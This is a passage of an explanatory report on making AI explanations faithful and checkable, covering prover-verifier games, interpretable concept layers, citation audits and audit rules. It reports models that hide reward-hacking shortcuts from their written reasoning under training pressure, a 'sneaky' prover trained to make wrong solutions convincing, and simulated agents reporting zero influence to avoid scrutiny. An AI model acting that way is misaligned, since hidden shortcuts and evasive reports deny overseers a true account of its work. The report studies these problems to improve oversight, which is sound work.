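The last two rows differ only in the judge's reward for reasoning that looks faithful, which raised accuracy by 1.6 to 1.8 points. Across all 12 comparisons, covering four formats and three sets of questions, the gain was 1.6 to 2.0 points.

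Before training, the model scored 2.6 to 3.7 points lower with the full format than with plain reasoning and an answer. After training, it scored higher with the full format. Part of that reversal may come from the reward for naming the right documents, which only formats with a document list could earn. The judge was also a larger model, with 30 billion parameters, so its reward added computation and another model's knowledge.

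The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, couldn't handle the full format, and training lowered its accuracy on 2WikiMHQA from 6.0% to 1.4%. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on example answers instead of using reinforcement learning lowered its accuracy by up to 8.3 points in 5 of 12 comparisons across the four formats that include reasoning.

None of these formats restricts the information the model can use to answer. Liu, Zhang and colleagues also define faithfulness as a property of the written text and don't claim that the text reveals how the model computed its answer.

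Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, reports that capability and interpretability improved together. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters and an extra layer just before its output. The layer makes the score of each possible next word an exact sum:

score = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder

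The labels come from a library of more than 33,000 concepts. The model can also identify the input words that mattered and retrieve similar training data. A reader can't check the validity of these explanations in the way they can check a cited source or a program.

To measure the concept layer's effect, Guide Labs trained models with and without it over a thousandfold range of computation. The layer lowered performance slightly, by an amount that didn't grow with scale, and the company's own measures of interpretability improved. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. We can't infer the layer's effect from that gap, because less training would also lower the scores. All these results come from the developer. The last two terms of the sum also let information reach the output without a human-readable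 label.

### Fluency and citation support

In 2023, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang audited four AI search engines in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. Citations fully supported only about half of the sentences in the engines' answers. The engines whose answers people found more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations, though four engines are too few to establish a general rule. Engines that copied closely from web pages gave answers that were easy to support with citations but less pleasant to read.

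*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* later found the same pattern by deliberately varying the style of the answers. As answers moved from quotation towards free text, people rated them as more useful, but fewer sentences had proper citations and checking took longer.

Fluency is now a poor guide to whether an explanation is correct or supported by its sources. The leading models all write fluently, but in tests by Onweller and colleagues, the share of claims supported by their sources ranged from 39% to 77%. For a simulation in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, Pan, Meng and Suk (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter language model to imitate a statistical model's predictions about students and explain them in prose. When the statistical model was inaccurate, the language model repeated its errors just as fluently.

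On real data about advanced maths courses and college enrolment, 98.8% of the explanations passed an automatic audit. The audit compares the prose with a breakdown of the prediction, such as 0.31 = 0.23 + 0.09 − 0.02 + 0.01. Here 0.23 is the average, 0.09 and −0.02 are the contributions of two facts about the student, and 0.01 is an unexplained remainder. Passing shows that the prose matches the breakdown, but not that the language model used those facts to reach its estimate.

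### Training prose against a checker

Another approach keeps the prose and trains the model to make it easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct answers to grade-school maths problems. This training made the model more accurate but less fluent. Its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

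Their remedy is a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns two roles. In the helpful role it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect ones that do.

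In its sneaky role, the prover exposes mistakes that the verifier misses, and the next verifier trains on them. Ideally, the verifier eventually accepts every helpful solution and rejects every incorrect solution that a similar prover could write.

Over the training rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and were correct much more often. The sneaky solutions became harder to judge, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Training worked with verifiers around a thousandth of the prover's size, measured in training computation, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. With a verifier as large as the prover, accuracy was high but the solutions were hard to follow.

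Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracy of Kirchner and colleagues' model at 60%, against 80% for the one trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their design overstated the loss of accuracy, because the same text had to solve the problem and persuade the verifier. They suggested having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution.

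Kim and Lee tried this with Llama-2-7B, an old and small model, on similar problems.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver, with a translator that rewrites its solution | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator removes almost all of the loss in accuracy, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found its solutions easier to check. They also acknowledge that the ordinary prover may have done badly because it had no chance to reason before writing its proof.

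Using a translator also means that the explanation doesn't produce the answer. The translator receives a finished solution and has to justify the same result, which is post-rationalization by design. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful when its answer matches the solver's, a much weaker condition than the usual one. When the solver is wrong, the faithful translator has to justify a wrong answer, as the sneaky one does, and the reader depends on the verifier to reject it.

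Even in the original game, the reward doesn't depend on how the prover reached its answer. Kirchner and colleagues say that legibility lets someone verify a solution while ignoring the reasoning behind it. Verifying the solution may be enough for a maths problem, but it isn't enough for a question such as why a bank refused a loan.

### What the training signal changes

Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, trained a model's internal states instead of its text. Their model writes an explanation followed by a short claim that a program can check, such as how a piece of code's running time grows with its input. During training, a simple classifier tries to predict the checker's result from the model's internal states at the words of the explanation. The total loss is:

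L = L_text + λ₁ L_claim + λ₂ L_states

The last term is low when the classifier succeeds. On code, its predictions scored 98.6% on the researchers' measure of agreement with the checker, compared with 28.6% without this term, but the prose didn't improve. Given selection sort, which puts a list in order, the model made correct claims about the running time but described the code as adding up a list in a single pass. Its explanations stated the right running time in only about 18% of cases, while guessing among three options would be right in 33%.

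Raising λ₂ from 1 to 10,000 made no difference, because that term has no direct effect on which words the model writes. The result is partly due to the training data, because Ananthula and Kumarappan trained the model to write prose using explanations that didn't match the code. The models were also no larger than GPT-2. Still, the experiment shows that a checker's result can be recovered from the internal states that produce an explanation even when the words, which are all a reader sees, are wrong.

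Training a model's written reasoning directly can also make it less likely to mention the shortcuts the model takes to earn its reward. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run of this kind. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

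If those signs track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number missing from the model's reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run without that pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the drop in mentions. The run with that pressure wasn't part of any released model, and most shortcuts still appeared in the reasoning. But a reviewer who counted only mentions would have concluded that the model was behaving better.

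The same risk applies to any reward for reasoning that looks faithful, including the judge's reward in the retrieval study. A higher score could mean that the model takes fewer shortcuts or that fewer of them are visible, and only an experiment on the answers can show which.

### Choosing what to audit

Such experiments take many runs, so an auditor can usually test only part of an explanation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, show that how the auditor chooses what to test can reward a model for leaving things out of its explanation.

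Suppose a model reports how much each of three facts influenced its answer to Dana, from 0 to 1. A fact's true influence is how often changing it changes the answer. Randomly changing the number of shirts from three to one, two, four or five changes the answer half the time, so its influence is 0.5. Moving Dana to an island always changes the answer, so her location has an influence of 1, and changing her name never does, so her name has an influence of 0. The auditor can test one fact, using three random replacements, and the model's penalty is the squared difference between the reported and measured influence.

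Three replacements give only a rough measurement. Even an honest report of 0.5 for the shirts has an expected penalty of 0.5 × 0.5 / 3 = 0.083 if the auditor tests it. The overall expected penalty depends on how the auditor picks the fact:

| How the auditor picks | Honest report | Shirts reported as 0 | Everything reported as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to reported importance | 0.028 | 0 | 0 |
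| At random | 0.028 | 0.111 | 0.444 |
| At random 10% of the time, otherwise in proportion | 0.028 | 0.011 | 0.044 |

Under the first rule, a model avoids all penalties by reporting that no fact had any influence. Random picks remove that advantage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used influences measured on real models to simulate an agent that always chooses the report with the highest reward. Under the first rule, it reported an influence of 0 for 36.9% of the facts to avoid scrutiny, but under the third, about 98% of its reports were truthful. A bonus for each reported fact instead led the agent to exaggerate the influence of facts that had none.

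The third rule isn't always enough. Their proof compares honesty only with reporting nothing, and in Dana's case hiding just the shirts is still better than being honest. The random share would have to exceed 25% to prevent that.

Five current language models nearly always chose the report with the highest payoff when the researchers listed the payoffs, but adapted much less when given only the rule. The main danger is therefore in training a model on audit results. An erasure test that alters only the facts in the explanation has the same weakness, so it should also alter facts that are not in the explanation.

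### Mixing formats

A system doesn't have to use one format for everything. It can write a program where the question allows it and answer in prose elsewhere. Suppose a shop's chatbot receives 1,000 questions, of which 600 concern prices, dates and quantities. With invented numbers, these are the right answers each format would give:

| Format | 600 routine questions | 400 other questions |
|---|---|---|
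| Program | 570 | 200 |
| Prose | 582 | 320 |

If *s* is the share of questions answered by a program, *a* the accuracy of those answers and *b* the accuracy of the prose answers, then:

total accuracy = s · a + (1 − s) · b

The mixed system scores 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.89. The system can also decline to answer some of the questions it would have answered in prose. If these are a share *d* of all questions, and it would have got a fraction *g* of them right:

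accuracy of answers given = (total accuracy − d · g) / (1 − d)

share of answers checkable = s / (1 − d)

| Policy | Answers given | Right answers | Accuracy of answers given | Checkable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose for everything | 1,000 | 902 | 90.2% | 0% |
| Programs for everything | 1,000 | 770 | 77.0% | 100% |
| Mixed | 1,000 | 890 | 89.0% | 60% |
| Mixed, declining 100 prose questions (45 would be right) | 900 | 845 | 93.9% | 66.7% |
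| Programs only, declining the other 400 | 600 | 570 | 95.0% | 100% |

Making 60% of the answers checkable lowers accuracy by only 1.2 points, because programs are only slightly less accurate than prose on the routine questions. Using programs for every question lowers accuracy by 13.2 points.

Declining to answer improves both percentages in the last two rows, but customers get fewer correct answers. The last policy is the most accurate, but it leaves 320 people without an answer when a prose answer would have been correct. Similarly, every answer that Clark and Katz's grammar check allowed was correct, but it allowed answers to as few as 25.5% of the questions.

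Declining questions can lower the share of answers that are checkable. If a translation check flags 50 of the 600 programs, 20 of them wrong, the mixed system can decline those 50 questions. Accuracy then rises to 860 out of 950, or 90.5%, but the checkable share falls to 57.9%.

Setting a target for the checkable share can also do harm. If the developer moves 50 of the other questions from prose to programs, and the accuracy of each format stays the same, the checkable share rises to 65% but the system answers 15 fewer questions correctly.

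These totals don't include corrections by staff who read the programs. The mixed system gives 12 fewer right answers than prose alone, and 30 of its programs are wrong. Staff would have to find and fix 12 of those 30 for the mixed system to match prose alone, and more than 12 for it to do better.
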